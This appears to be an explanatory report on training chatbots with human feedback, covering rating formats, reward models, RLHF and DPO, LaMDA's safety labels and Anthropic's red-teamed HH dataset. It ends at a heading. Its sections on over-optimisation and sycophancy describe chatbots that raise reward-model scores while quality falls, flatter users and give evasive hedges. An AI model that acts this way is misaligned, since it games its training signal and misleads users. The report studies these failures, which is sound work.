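# Training conversational agents with textual human feedback on toxicity, helpfulness and niceness

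## How human judgements become training data

A conversational agent, or chatbot, is a program that answers people in ordinary language. Almost every current one is built on a large language model, a neural network that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. A model trained only to predict text converses poorly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model with no further training, continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output begins with George W. Bush but goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar of 2009, like the unrelated text around such a sentence on a web page. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gives only Bush's name and his dates in office.

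Developers call the further training post-training, and part of it depends on people's opinions of the chatbot's replies. Raters, who are usually paid, judge replies on some quality, or criterion, such as whether they make sense or whether they insult anyone. The developer then adjusts the model to produce more of what raters liked. Researchers tried this on simulated robots and Atari games in 2017, then on text summaries, and by 2022 they were using it to train general assistants. The adjustment can use only the information in the recorded judgements, so the form in which a developer collects them matters a lot.

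### One message, three replies

Suppose a user writes that their sourdough starter smells of nail-polish remover and asks whether to throw it away. (The smell usually means that the culture has run out of food, and regular feeding cures it.) The chatbot generates three candidate replies:

- A curt one: "No. It needs feeding."
- A warm one: "Oh no, after all the care you've put into it! Sadly that smell means it has spoiled, so throw it out and start afresh. You'll do brilliantly."
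- A rude one: "No, you've starved it, which takes some doing. Keep a spoonful and add 50 g each of flour and water every twelve hours. Try to remember this time, genius."

Each has something wrong with it, and different kinds of feedback catch different faults.

| Reply | Labels from a rater | Comment from a rater | The user's next message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curt | sensible, not toxic, partly helpful | "Correct but brusque, and it doesn't say how much or how often." | "feed it how much?" |
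| Warm | sensible, not toxic, unhelpful | "Lovely tone, wrong advice. That smell means hunger." | "aw thank you, binning it now" |
| Rude | sensible, toxic, helpful | "Right answer, with quantities. Cut the 'genius'." | "wow. ok, fed it" |

Raters can use the labels to record the insult and, if they know about sourdough, the bad advice, but the form has no field for the coldness of the curt reply. The comments cover all three problems, but they take raters longer to write, and the training procedure needs a way to use free text. The users' messages take no extra work to collect and come from the person who had the problem, but they can be misleading, since the friendliest one thanks the chatbot for advice that killed a healthy starter.

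Fourth, the rater can compare the replies by ranking them from best to worst, perhaps curt, then rude, then warm. The developer stores this ranking as three pairs: curt over rude, curt over warm, and rude over warm. The pairs don't record why the rater preferred the curt reply to the rude one. A rater who knew nothing about baking might have ranked the warm reply first, and that ranking would look just as trustworthy in the data.

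In *Bridging the Gap*, a survey of feedback for text generation, Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues (2023) treat all of these as functions that take an input and one or more outputs and return feedback, which may be a number, an ordering or a piece of text. They note that people find it hard to reduce a complex reply to a single score, and that rankings tend to be easier to collect. Neither format gives details about what went wrong. Raters can also score several criteria separately, as in the table's column of labels, or edit the reply, which here would mean deleting one word.

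### What counts as textual feedback

"Textual feedback" can mean three different things. The first is a phrase from a fixed list, such as "toxic" or "very helpful", which holds no more information than a number would, though a language model can process it as ordinary text. The second is a free comment, in which the rater chooses what to mention. The third is a user's ordinary reply, which wasn't written as feedback, so someone has to infer, for example, that "feed it how much?" means the previous answer left something out.

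*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) groups together feedback from a person, the model itself, another model and a software tool. This is reasonable for many engineering purposes, since a training procedure handles the text in the same way whatever its source, but not for learning what people find rude or kind. Developers now often replace human raters with a language model that judges replies against written principles, because this is cheap and fast. The judge can have the same faults as the model it judges. Tayal and colleagues report that self-correction gets worse when critic and writer share blind spots. For example, a judge with the wrong fact about sourdough is likely to approve a warm reply that repeats the error.

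The same survey arranges training methods by how much of the feedback text they keep, from full critiques down to a single number. In one of its examples, the judgement that response A is better "because it addresses the edge case" becomes a preference pair, which cannot record the reason. The survey also describes rankings as "verbal preference judgments". That use of "verbal" is too broad to be useful here, and this report does not count a bare ranking as textual feedback.

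### Four criteria

A reply is sensible if it makes sense in context and does not contradict anything said earlier in the conversation. This is a low standard, and it does not require the reply to be true. The warm reply about the starter easily meets it. LaMDA, Google's 2022 dialogue model, had separate labels for sensible, specific, interesting and safe replies.

Toxicity means insulting, hateful, threatening or otherwise abusive language, but each study defines its limits differently. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described OpenAI's InstructGPT, the best-known early assistant trained on comparisons. In one of the paper's tests, raters used the definition "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable text" and a scale from 0 to 2, on which 1 included text that only some people would consider toxic. They also rated relative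 toxicity, which is whether the output was more or less toxic than one would expect from the text before it. The two ratings can differ when the input is itself abusive.

Helpfulness is how far a reply gives the user what they asked for or need. The InstructGPT instructions define it as following the user's intention, which includes writing clearly, answering the question the user meant even if they phrased it badly, and not rambling. Raters have to guess at that intention because they did not write the prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a rater may misread what the person who wrote the prompt wanted.

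Niceness, meaning how pleasant, warm or friendly a reply is, has no agreed label. Researchers measure stand-ins: the tone of the reply, positive sentiment in users' messages, or the absence of insults. These measures can disagree. A curt reply can be free of insults without being warm, and a warm reply can earn a user's thanks with a wrong answer. The InstructGPT instructions list kindness under "harmless", in the same item as not denigrating groups. Harmlessness is broader than low toxicity, since it covers any content that could hurt someone, including politely worded bad advice.

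Warmth is also hard to isolate. Lambert gives two possible answers to a user panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt answer says it will be fine and recommends a few run-throughs, some sleep and less overthinking. The warm answer acknowledges the stress, then suggests one quick practice run and picking the one or two points the audience should remember. Most people would prefer the warm answer, but it is also more specific, so their preference would not show whether they liked the sympathy or the advice.

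Vague criteria also cause problems. Ouyang and colleagues first asked raters whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required raters to speculate too much about how someone might use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the output denigrates a protected class or would be inappropriate for a customer assistant to say.

### From judgement to model

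The simplest way to use a judgement is to fine-tune on good replies. The developer keeps the replies that raters approved, or has raters write good ones, and trains the model to predict them as it would any other text. Fernandes and colleagues point out that this wastes the information in rejected replies. In the sourdough case, discarding the rude reply also discards the quantities it contains. Some variants therefore train the model to predict the feedback as well as the reply, which allows written comments to be used in training.

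Reranking leaves the chatbot's model unchanged. The chatbot generates n replies to each message, a scoring model rates them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Researchers also call this best-of-n sampling. It is simple and often effective, but the chatbot has to generate n replies every time, and the user can never receive one better than the best of those n.

The scoring model is usually a reward model, a language model whose last layer outputs one number instead of a next word. Developers fit it to comparisons with a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If reply A has score a and reply B has score b, then

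P(rater prefers A to B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

If the reward model gives the curt reply 1.5 and the rude reply 0.5, the difference is 1, and the formula puts the chance that a rater prefers the curt reply at 73%. A difference of 2 would make the chance 88%, and equal scores would make it 50%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices of real raters as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's actual choice. Here it is 0.31 if the rater chose the curt reply and 1.31 if they chose the rude one, so unexpected choices change the scores most. Adding ten to every score would change nothing, because the formula uses only the difference between scores.

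A single score combines all of a response's good and bad qualities. An insult and a factual error both lower it, and a model trained on that score has no other information with which to distinguish them.

RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses the reward model to change the chatbot itself. The chatbot writes replies to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more probable. Developers normally subtract a KL penalty (the letters stand for Kullback and Leibler, who devised the underlying measure of how far two probability distributions lie apart). For a reply y, the quantity that training tries to raise is

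score(y) − β × log( p_new(y) / p_start(y) ),

where p_start is the probability of the reply under the starting model, p_new its probability under the model in training, and β a constant that the developer sets. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the reasons for the penalty: it keeps the chatbot near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the chatbot from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. InstructGPT used a β of 0.02. At that setting, a reply that training has made a hundred times as probable loses about 0.09 points, which is little against the one-point gap between the curt reply and the rude one.

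Ouyang and colleagues combined these steps in InstructGPT, in the order that became standard. They started from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and hired about 40 contractors. They first fine-tuned the model on sample answers to about 13,000 prompts, most of them written by the contractors. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked four to nine outputs each, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings, then used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full-sized GPT-3.

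The toxicity results show that the method depends on the instructions given to raters. When prompted to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. This advantage disappeared without that request, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. This fits the raters' priorities during training, when they put helpfulness to the user above harmlessness. That order changed only in the final evaluations. A smaller oddity is that when a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict it. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such hedging came partly from their instruction to reward humility about what one knows.

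Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal as RLHF without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that, for any set of scores, the best possible chatbot under the KL penalty gives each reply its starting probability multiplied by e^(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the score gives β × log( p_new / p_start ) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the scores of two replies to the same prompt. The developer can therefore train the chatbot directly on pairs of replies, using its own change in probabilities as the score.

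If β = 0.1 and training has so far made the curt reply four times as probable as at the start and the rude reply half as probable, the implied gap in scores is 0.1 × ln 8, or about 0.21. This corresponds to a 55% chance that a rater prefers the curt reply. If the data contain that preference, training keeps widening the gap, and it has the largest effect on pairs that the chatbot still ranks in the wrong order. In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat the usual RLHF algorithm. By late 2023, many developers of open models were using it.

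Preference training is now only one part of post-training. Lambert lists it alongside instruction fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The last of these suits mathematics and other tasks where a program can check the answer. No program can check whether a reply was kind, so tone and manner still depend largely on human judgements like those described here.

### When the score rises and quality falls

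A reward model estimates how raters would judge a reply, based on a limited sample of their judgements. If a chatbot trains against it for long enough, the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls, a problem researchers call over-optimisation. For example, if raters mildly favour sympathetic openings, the reward model can pick up the pattern and the chatbot can learn to commiserate with every user, whatever the topic. The score doesn't reflect that the advice has become worse. Sycophancy is a closely related problem that appears when training rewards pleasing replies.

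Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting human ratings repeatedly would have cost too much, so they replaced the raters with one large reward model and treated its scores as the gold standard. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 pairs of replies labelled by the large one. As they optimised against the smaller models, the gold score rose to a peak and then declined. For reranking, the gold score followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β is unrelated to the one in the penalty). The curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao et al. chose the formula from runs with up to 1,000 candidate replies per prompt, and it then predicted the results with 60,000.

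Random error in the reward model explains only part of this. Suppose each score is true quality plus independent noise, and the two vary equally. Then, at least for bell-shaped noise, on average half of any gain in score reflects better quality and the rest is noise, so quality would rise more slowly than the score but would not fall. The observed decline must have another cause as well, such as kinds of reply that the reward model systematically misjudges and that the chatbot produces only when it is strongly optimised for a high score.

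In these experiments, the KL penalty mostly acted like stopping training early. It kept the chatbot closer to its starting point, but the gold score at a given distance from that point was no better. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also reports over-optimisation in DPO and similar methods, which do not use a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts as a proxy for true quality, and correcting for reply length did not fix the problem.

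More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling on the true gain that grows with the square root of either the KL divergence allowed or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. When the number of comparisons sets the limit, going from a thousand to a million raises the ceiling by a factor of only about 1.4. Allowing more divergence than the logarithm does not raise the ceiling and risks over-optimisation. Their experiments, with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, closely fit the square root of the logarithm, although a plain logarithm fit about as well for the smallest reward model. A model supplied the labels here too, and Aouad and colleagues leave testing with human raters to later work.

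### When raters disagree

All of this assumes that there is a human judgement to predict. Inter-rater agreement measures how far raters give the same answer, and raw percentages flatter it. If two raters each call 10% of replies toxic, entirely at random, they will still agree on 82% of them, mostly because both said "not toxic". Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

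Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two raters who agree on 91% of the replies in this example disagree on 9%. That is half the 18% expected by chance, so their alpha is only about 0.5.

Ouyang and colleagues report raw agreement of 72.6% among their training raters, which they call quite high for so complex a task. If chance agreement on a two-way choice is 50%, this corresponds to an alpha of roughly 0.45. In a separate test, the reward models did about as well as the people, correctly predicting 72.4% of choices by raters whose data they had trained on and 69.6% of choices by other raters.

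The Bradley-Terry formula treats such disagreement as noise around one true difference in quality, which it sometimes is. But suppose half the raters reject the rude reply because of the word "genius", while the other half prefer it because it gives the quantities. The comparisons then split evenly, and the reward model gives both replies the same score, just as it would if nobody could tell them apart. Such a split could seldom have shown up in InstructGPT's data, because most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each to save money.

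## LaMDA: separate labels for sensible, specific, interesting and safe replies

Google's dialogue researchers asked raters several yes-or-no questions about every reply and trained a model to predict each answer, whereas InstructGPT's raters ranked whole replies. The researchers first used the questions to evaluate a chatbot and only later to train one.

### Meena, and why making sense is not enough

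Meena was a Google chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversation. To compare it with other chatbots, *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong et al., 2020) asked crowdworkers whether each reply made sense in context and, if it did, whether it was specific to that context. If someone says they love tennis, "That's nice" is a sensible reply but not a specific one, because it would suit dozens of other remarks. A reply that mentions Roger Federer would be specific, because it relates to tennis.

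Adiwardana and colleagues added the second question, on specificity, because a chatbot can score well on sensibleness by saying almost nothing. They demonstrated this with GenericBot, a program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters found 70% of its replies sensible, against 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot from Microsoft. Optimising a chatbot for sensibleness alone would therefore push it towards replies like GenericBot's. On specificity, GenericBot scored zero and DialoGPT 39%. The sensibleness and specificity average (SSA) is the mean of the two percentages, and it correctly ranks DialoGPT, at 51%, above GenericBot, at 35%.

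In free conversation, the full version of Meena reached an SSA of 79%, compared with 86% for people talking to each other. People's replies made sense 97% of the time but were specific only 75% of the time, since people also run out of things to say.

Agreement between raters was moderate. They agreed on sensibleness 76% of the time (Krippendorff's alpha 0.42) and on specificity 66% of the time (alpha 0.30). More subjective questions had produced less agreement in pilot studies, which was one reason for asking only about these two qualities. Niceness was not rated separately, so a chatbot gets no credit under the SSA for an empathetic reply unless it is also sensible and specific. XiaoIce, a Mandarin chatbot designed for long-term engagement, had an SSA of only 31%, although the volunteers who talked to it reported that its replies showed empathy and personality. The test was also somewhat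 unfair to XiaoIce, because volunteers shared an account and could not reset its memory between conversations.

Adiwardana and colleagues used these ratings only to compare chatbots. Meena's own training consisted entirely of predicting text.

### What LaMDA's raters had to decide

LaMDA, short for Language Models for Dialog Applications, was Meena's much larger successor, with up to 137 billion parameters and 1.56 trillion words of training text. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) kept Meena's two questions, whether a reply is sensible and whether it is specific. They added a third, whether it is interesting, because a sensible and specific reply can still be useless. In their example, a person asks how to throw a ball and is told to pick it up and then throw it.

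The instructions for the three quality questions were short:

- Does the response make sense? Raters used their common sense and answered no if anything seemed confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong.
- Is it specific? They answered no if the reply seemed at all generic.
- Is it interesting? They answered yes if it would probably catch someone's attention or arouse curiosity, or if it was insightful, unexpected or witty.

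Raters who were unsure had to choose the unfavourable answer. If a rater did not find the reply sensible, the form skipped the questions about whether it was specific and interesting and recorded both answers as no. A reply rated sensible but not specific automatically counted as uninteresting.

Five people rated each reply, and a label needed at least three clear yes votes, so a "maybe" did not count towards it. The order of the questions made the later labels harder to earn. If exactly three raters found a reply sensible, all three also had to call it specific for it to get that label, because the other two could no longer vote yes.

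### Safety rules, and conversations meant to break them

A reply can be sensible, specific and interesting and still be dangerous. Thoppilan and colleagues therefore wrote three groups of rules that LaMDA's replies should never violate. One group covers risks of harm, including gratuitous profanity, instructions for violence or self-harm, medical or financial advice, and anything that promotes alcohol or gambling. Another covers unjust treatment of people, such as slurs, dehumanising comparisons and claims that some group is inferior. The third covers harmful misinformation and divisive opinions, including support for a political candidate.

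These rules cover much more than toxicity, but they don't cover ordinary rudeness to the user. The sarcastic "genius" in the sourdough example probably breaks none of them.

To collect replies to judge, the researchers had people talk to LaMDA in three ways. In natural conversations, participants chose any topic they liked. In sensitive ones, they opened with a subject they considered controversial or uncomfortable. In adversarial ones, they tried on every turn to provoke an unsafe reply. The researchers warned all participants that the chatbot had no safety filter. When adversarial participants succeeded, they pressed a thumbs-down button, and they could also pick a reason from a menu, explain what was wrong and suggest a better reply. The explanations and suggested replies are free-text feedback, but the training that Thoppilan and colleagues describe doesn't use them. They also found that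 most participants discovered the common problems and missed the rare ones.

Three other people then judged each of LaMDA's replies, answering yes, no or maybe for each safety objective. This was an early form of the rule-by-rule judgement that DeepMind later used for its chatbot Sparrow. A reply counted as safe if, for every objective, at least two of the three raters said the reply did not violate it. Taken literally, this rule allows a reply to count as safe even when all three raters find something wrong with it. If one rater objects to it as medical advice, another as a stereotype and the third as misinformation, the reply still has two votes in its favour on every objective.

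Raters labelled 41,810 of the 48,348 replies as safe, or about 86%. They marked 5,570 as harmful, 2,560 as biased and 1,260 as misinformation. These counts add up to more than the 6,538 unsafe replies because many replies fell into more than one category.

The safety set comprised about 8,000 conversations. For quality, the researchers collected 6,400 conversations of 14 to 30 turns. Their paper gives the total as 121,000 turns in the text but 61,000 in a summary table, without explaining the difference. The larger figure works out at about 19 turns per conversation, which fits the stated range, and the smaller is almost exactly half of it, so the table may count only LaMDA's turns. The labelled data amounted to less than 0.001% of LaMDA's pre-training text.

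### One model that writes replies and rates them

LaMDA used a single network both to write replies and to rate them, with no separate reward model. Thoppilan and colleagues wrote each label as text at the end of its conversation. A rating example contained the conversation so far, a marker that opens the reply, the reply, and then the name of a criterion with a rating, such as "SENSIBLE 1", "INTERESTING 0" or "UNSAFE 0". On these examples, training penalised the model only for errors in predicting the rating. Other examples ended with the reply, and the model learned to write replies from those.

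To rate how sensible a new reply is, the system adds the word "SENSIBLE" after it and uses the probability the model gives to "1" as the next token (a word or piece of a word). This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation and the reply, and each further criterion needs only a few more tokens.

In use, LaMDA generates several candidate replies to each message. The system discards any whose predicted safety falls below a threshold, and ranks the others by

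3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting).

The researchers settled on the triple weight for sensibleness because it worked well across all their measures.

Here is an invented example. A user says that they can't sleep the night before an exam, and LaMDA produces three candidates:

| Invented reply | P(sensible) | P(specific) | P(interesting) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That sounds hard." | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 3.15 |
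| "Write your worries down and leave the list in another room." | 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 4.00 |
| "A large whisky at ten. Churchill ran a war on it." | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 4.71 |

The whisky reply has the highest score, but it promotes alcohol. Suppose the model gives it a 40% chance of being safe and the threshold is 80%. The system removes it, and the user receives the advice about the list. If safety were instead a fourth term in the sum, with a weight of one, and the list reply had a 95% chance of being safe, the whisky reply would win by 5.11 to 4.95 because its higher scores on the other terms would outweigh its lower safety score.

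Because of the order of the questions, every interesting reply is also specific and every specific reply is also sensible. The formula therefore gives an expected number of points, with zero for nonsense, three for a sensible but generic reply, four for a specific one and five for an interesting one. GenericBot, at 70% sensible, would average 2.1. A specific but dull reply needs a 75% chance of making sense to score as high as a generic one that certainly does. The ranking therefore still favours cautious replies, although much less than ranking by sensibleness alone would.

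Thoppilan and colleagues also used the ratings to select training data. They ran the trained model over 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the original training text and kept the 800,000 that it rated safe, sensible, specific and interesting. They then fine-tuned LaMDA to write replies like those. The raters' judgements thus affected both which candidate replies LaMDA generated and which one it chose, without any reinforcement learning.

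### Results by model size

The researchers built LaMDA in three sizes and compared each with a version that had no fine-tuning. They measured quality on replies to 1,477 short conversations that Adiwardana and colleagues had assembled for Meena, and safety on 1,458 turns of adversarial conversation kept out of training. Groundedness is the percentage of replies making factual claims that are supported by a known source. All other figures are percentages of all replies.

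| Model | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Safe | Grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, no fine-tuning | 76.6 | 46.5 | 10.8 | 84.8 | 45.0 |
| 8 billion, no fine-tuning | 79.1 | 46.5 | 11.3 | 87.5 | 47.1 |
| 137 billion, no fine-tuning | 80.2 | 49.8 | 15.8 | 88.0 | 57.9 |
| LaMDA, 2 billion | 81.8 | 74.8 | 23.4 | 93.8 | 53.0 |
| LaMDA, 8 billion | 88.0 | 77.4 | 22.2 | 93.5 | 64.6 |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 92.3 | 79.0 | 25.7 | 95.2 | 73.2 |

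Scale alone did little for safety. Without fine-tuning, the largest model produced safe replies 88.0% of the time, compared with 84.8% for the smallest, though it was nearly seventy times as large. Fine-tuning the smallest model raised its rate to 93.8%. Thoppilan and colleagues had expected something like this, since a model that only predicts text reproduces the mixture of safe and unsafe writing in its training data, and a bigger model does so more faithfully. They also say that scale combined with fine-tuning improves safety significantly, but the table only weakly supports this. The fine-tuned models differ by less than two points, and with 1,458 test replies the gap between the smallest and the largest could plausibly be chance.

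Sensibleness, by contrast, improved with both fine-tuning and model size. Thoppilan and colleagues estimate that matching 92.3% sensibleness without fine-tuning might take a model several orders of magnitude larger than 137 billion parameters. Interestingness stayed low across all models, and a majority of raters found even the best model's replies interesting only about a quarter of the time.

Some of LaMDA's replies were poor despite these averages. When someone asked which essential oils to use for a kidney infection, the model without fine-tuning answered "Uranium", while LaMDA said to see a doctor. But when someone said they were depressed and asked what to do, LaMDA recommended watching stand-up comedy to forget about it. The model without fine-tuning suggested a walk, a call to a friend and, if those failed, a psychiatrist. Thoppilan and colleagues concede that some of LaMDA's replies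 remain problematic. They also describe faults that are hard to catch by judging one reply at a time, such as repeatedly promising to answer a question later or trying to end the conversation early.

Keeping the criteria separate lets a developer see when they move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) put LaMDA's questions to 189 crowdworkers who had held the conversations themselves. They compared GPT-3 with a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. The fine-tuned model made sense more often (94% against 89%) but was specific less often (83% against 92%). When the researchers told it "I have a cat" five times, it asked for the cat's name every time. Users were equally inclined to keep talking to either model, and Lee and colleagues suspect that plain GPT-3's specificity made up for its other faults. These percentages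 are not comparable with LaMDA's, because users marked only the replies that failed, whereas LaMDA's replies failed by default.

### Claims that only sound right

LaMDA's instructions required raters to reject factual errors, a stricter standard than the usual definition of sensibleness. But they also told raters to rely on common sense, which isn't enough to catch errors about technical subjects such as the chemistry of a sourdough starter. The model's own ratings also do little to catch these errors, because the same network writes and rates the replies.

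Thoppilan and colleagues report an exchange in which one of them asked LaMDA about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne. Its first draft praised her work and added that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró. The claim is fluent, specific and rather interesting, but it is almost impossible, because Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s and Gascoigne had her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s. A rater would have to look up the dates to see the problem.

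The researchers gave some crowdworkers a search system, a calculator and a translator, and asked them to correct LaMDA's replies instead of labelling them. The crowdworkers first decided which claims needed checking. They did not check common knowledge or remarks about the chatbot's improvised persona, such as a claim to have baked three cakes last week. For other claims, they typed search queries, read the results and rewrote the reply to agree with them, adding a link if they had used the open web. The researchers collected about 40,000 turns this way, and another 9,000 in which raters marked queries or rewrites as correct or incorrect.

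LaMDA then learned to imitate the whole process. It drafts a reply, then generates either a query for the tools or a finished answer for the user. The first word of this output determines where it goes. Search results feed into the next round, and the number of rounds is capped. In the Gascoigne conversation, LaMDA searched twice, dropped the claim about Miró and told the user, with a link, that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement before she took up sculpture.

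The measure of success was groundedness:

groundedness = factual replies that a known source supports / all replies with claims about the outside world.

A chatbot could raise this ratio by making fewer claims, much as GenericBot raised its sensibleness. Thoppilan and colleagues therefore also report informativeness, which divides the same numerator by all replies. A reply with no factual claim, such as "That's a great idea", leaves groundedness unchanged but lowers informativeness. For the largest LaMDA, groundedness was 73.2% and informativeness 62.3%. Dividing informativeness by groundedness implies that about 85% of its replies contained factual claims, up from about 71% without fine-tuning, so it did not improve by making fewer claims.

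Still, more than a quarter of LaMDA's factual replies were not supported by a source. In one conversation, it correctly denied that Yuri Gagarin had landed on the Moon, but soon afterwards said he had brought back moon rocks. Cheng and Thoppilan (2022), in the Google blog post *LaMDA*, say that grounding replies in sources does not guarantee accuracy, but lets users judge a reply by the reliability of its source.

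People who use a chatbot can be fooled just as raters can. Lee and colleagues also had crowdworkers solve crosswords with a model's help. Users found the instruction-tuned GPT-3 the most helpful, but it clearly improved their accuracy on only one of five puzzles, and on another they did worse with it. Lee and colleagues suggest that confident, fluent misinformation may feel helpful.

The researchers tested LaMDA's helpfulness in two roles, Mount Everest teaching facts about itself and a music recommender. They counted a reply as helpful only if raters found it both useful and correct after doing their own search. LaMDA's replies were helpful 65% of the time as Everest and 57% as the music recommender, compared with 18% and 31% for the model without fine-tuning. When asked how tall it was, the model without fine-tuning, playing Everest, replied that the user was probably not worthy of such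 information. Thoppilan and colleagues class this rudeness as a safety problem, although their list of rules doesn't obviously cover it.

### A weak human baseline

Thoppilan and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to write replies to the test conversations and had raters score them in the same way. LaMDA came close to the human scores on several measures and exceeded them on interestingness. The researchers caution against reading much into this, because the crowdworkers had no extensive training or incentive to write well, and it is hard to write interesting replies on demand for little pay. The Meena study supports this caution, since its crowdworkers wrote specific replies to the same conversations only 69% of the time.

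The safety and groundedness results are more revealing, because LaMDA fell short of even this modest standard. It was more informative than crowdworkers without search tools, but far less informative than those who had them.

### Whose judgements the labels record

The people who talked to LaMDA to produce replies for safety rating, and the people who rated those replies, all lived in the United States, and the researchers developed the safety rules for American society. Of the people in the safety conversations who answered a survey, 56% were between 25 and 34, none was 65 or older, and about nine in ten had a degree. The 116 raters were somewhat more varied, with 34% in that age group and 77% holding degrees. Thoppilan and colleagues say that the two groups may not reflect LaMDA's eventual users, and that no single set of safety rules and labels can accommodate cultures whose norms conflict.

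Raters considered many separate safety objectives, but Thoppilan and colleagues merged their answers into one safety score, so a developer can't penalize slurs more heavily than stock tips. The score does not distinguish a mildly unsuitable reply from an appalling one. It also leaves out slow harms, such as a user's growing dependence on the chatbot. The researchers did not examine how their raters disagreed, which the later DICES dataset was built to study.

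The LaMDA paper argues that politeness and agreeability differ from safety and need separate measurement, because a harmless reply can still feel awkwardly formal or overfamiliar, and cultures disagree about what is too formal or too familiar. LaMDA's training had no label for these qualities. Later in 2022, Google opened AI Test Kitchen, an app for trying out LaMDA, to the public in New Zealand (Google, 2022). Testers could rate each reply as "nice, offensive, off topic, or untrue", and Google planned to use the ratings to improve future products.

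## Anthropic's assistant and Sparrow: broad judgements of harm against written rules

After LaMDA appeared, two other developers took opposite approaches to asking raters about harm. Anthropic, an AI company, let raters decide largely for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, wrote 23 short rules for its chatbot Sparrow and asked raters about each rule separately.

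### Two collections with opposite instructions

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained an assistant with 52 billion parameters. A crowdworker typed a message, saw two replies and chose one, and the conversation continued from the chosen reply. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Workers also marked how strongly they preferred their choice. The researchers threw out the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight.

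The workers had two tasks. In the first, they asked for advice or for help with any text-based job, and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the second, they "red-teamed" the assistant, meaning they tried to provoke bad behaviour, and picked the more harmful reply. This let them push a bad conversation as far as it would go. For training, the researchers reversed the red-teaming choices, so that the less harmful reply counted as the better one. In total they collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons, now known as the HH dataset (for "helpful and harmless"). Other researchers have reused it widely, including for the ALT method described later.

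Bai and colleagues wanted to test a training method, not prescribe values, so they left both words mostly undefined. Their instructions did say that the assistant should help as a friend or an expert would, and always be polite and friendly. Someone describing a difficult personal situation may need empathy, whereas someone with a practical question probably wants a concise answer. Niceness was therefore part of helpfulness, and a worker choosing between the warm and curt sourdough replies would have weighed tone, completeness and accuracy together.

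"Harmful" was just as broad. Anthropic instructed red-teaming workers to make the assistant say obnoxious, offensive and harmful things, and suggested in a later message that they could also treat confident factual errors as harmful. Workers could therefore choose an insult, a plan for a bank robbery or a false medical claim as the more harmful response.

### How far raters and researchers agreed

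Anthropic selected crowdworkers by checking samples of their writing, not by measuring how well their choices matched anyone else's. The researchers reasoned that people who held more interesting conversations would also judge replies better. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for the lack of stricter checks. But when they first picked out the most prolific workers, about 20 people had produced some 80% of the data.

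The researchers labelled about 320 comparisons themselves and agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, which they call poor. If chance agreement is 50%, this corresponds to an alpha of about 0.26. InstructGPT's alpha is roughly 0.45, but that figure measures agreement among raters, not between raters and researchers.

Part of the gap may come from the difficulty of the conversations. Workers who often raised difficult subjects tended to get lower agreement scores, because two replies to a sophisticated question are harder to tell apart. The sample may also have been unusually hard, since the reward model's accuracy was several points lower on it than on the full test set.

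The largest reward model was trained on noisy labels from crowdworkers, yet it agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, perhaps because a model fitted to many thousands of choices averages out individual mistakes. But averaging can't remove mistakes that most workers make. Workers often preferred replies containing links that did not work, even though the instructions warned that the assistant invents web addresses. In one test the researchers wrote, the reward model strongly preferred a fluent but subtly wrong account of the US Electoral College to an admission of ignorance.

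### Why evasive replies scored well

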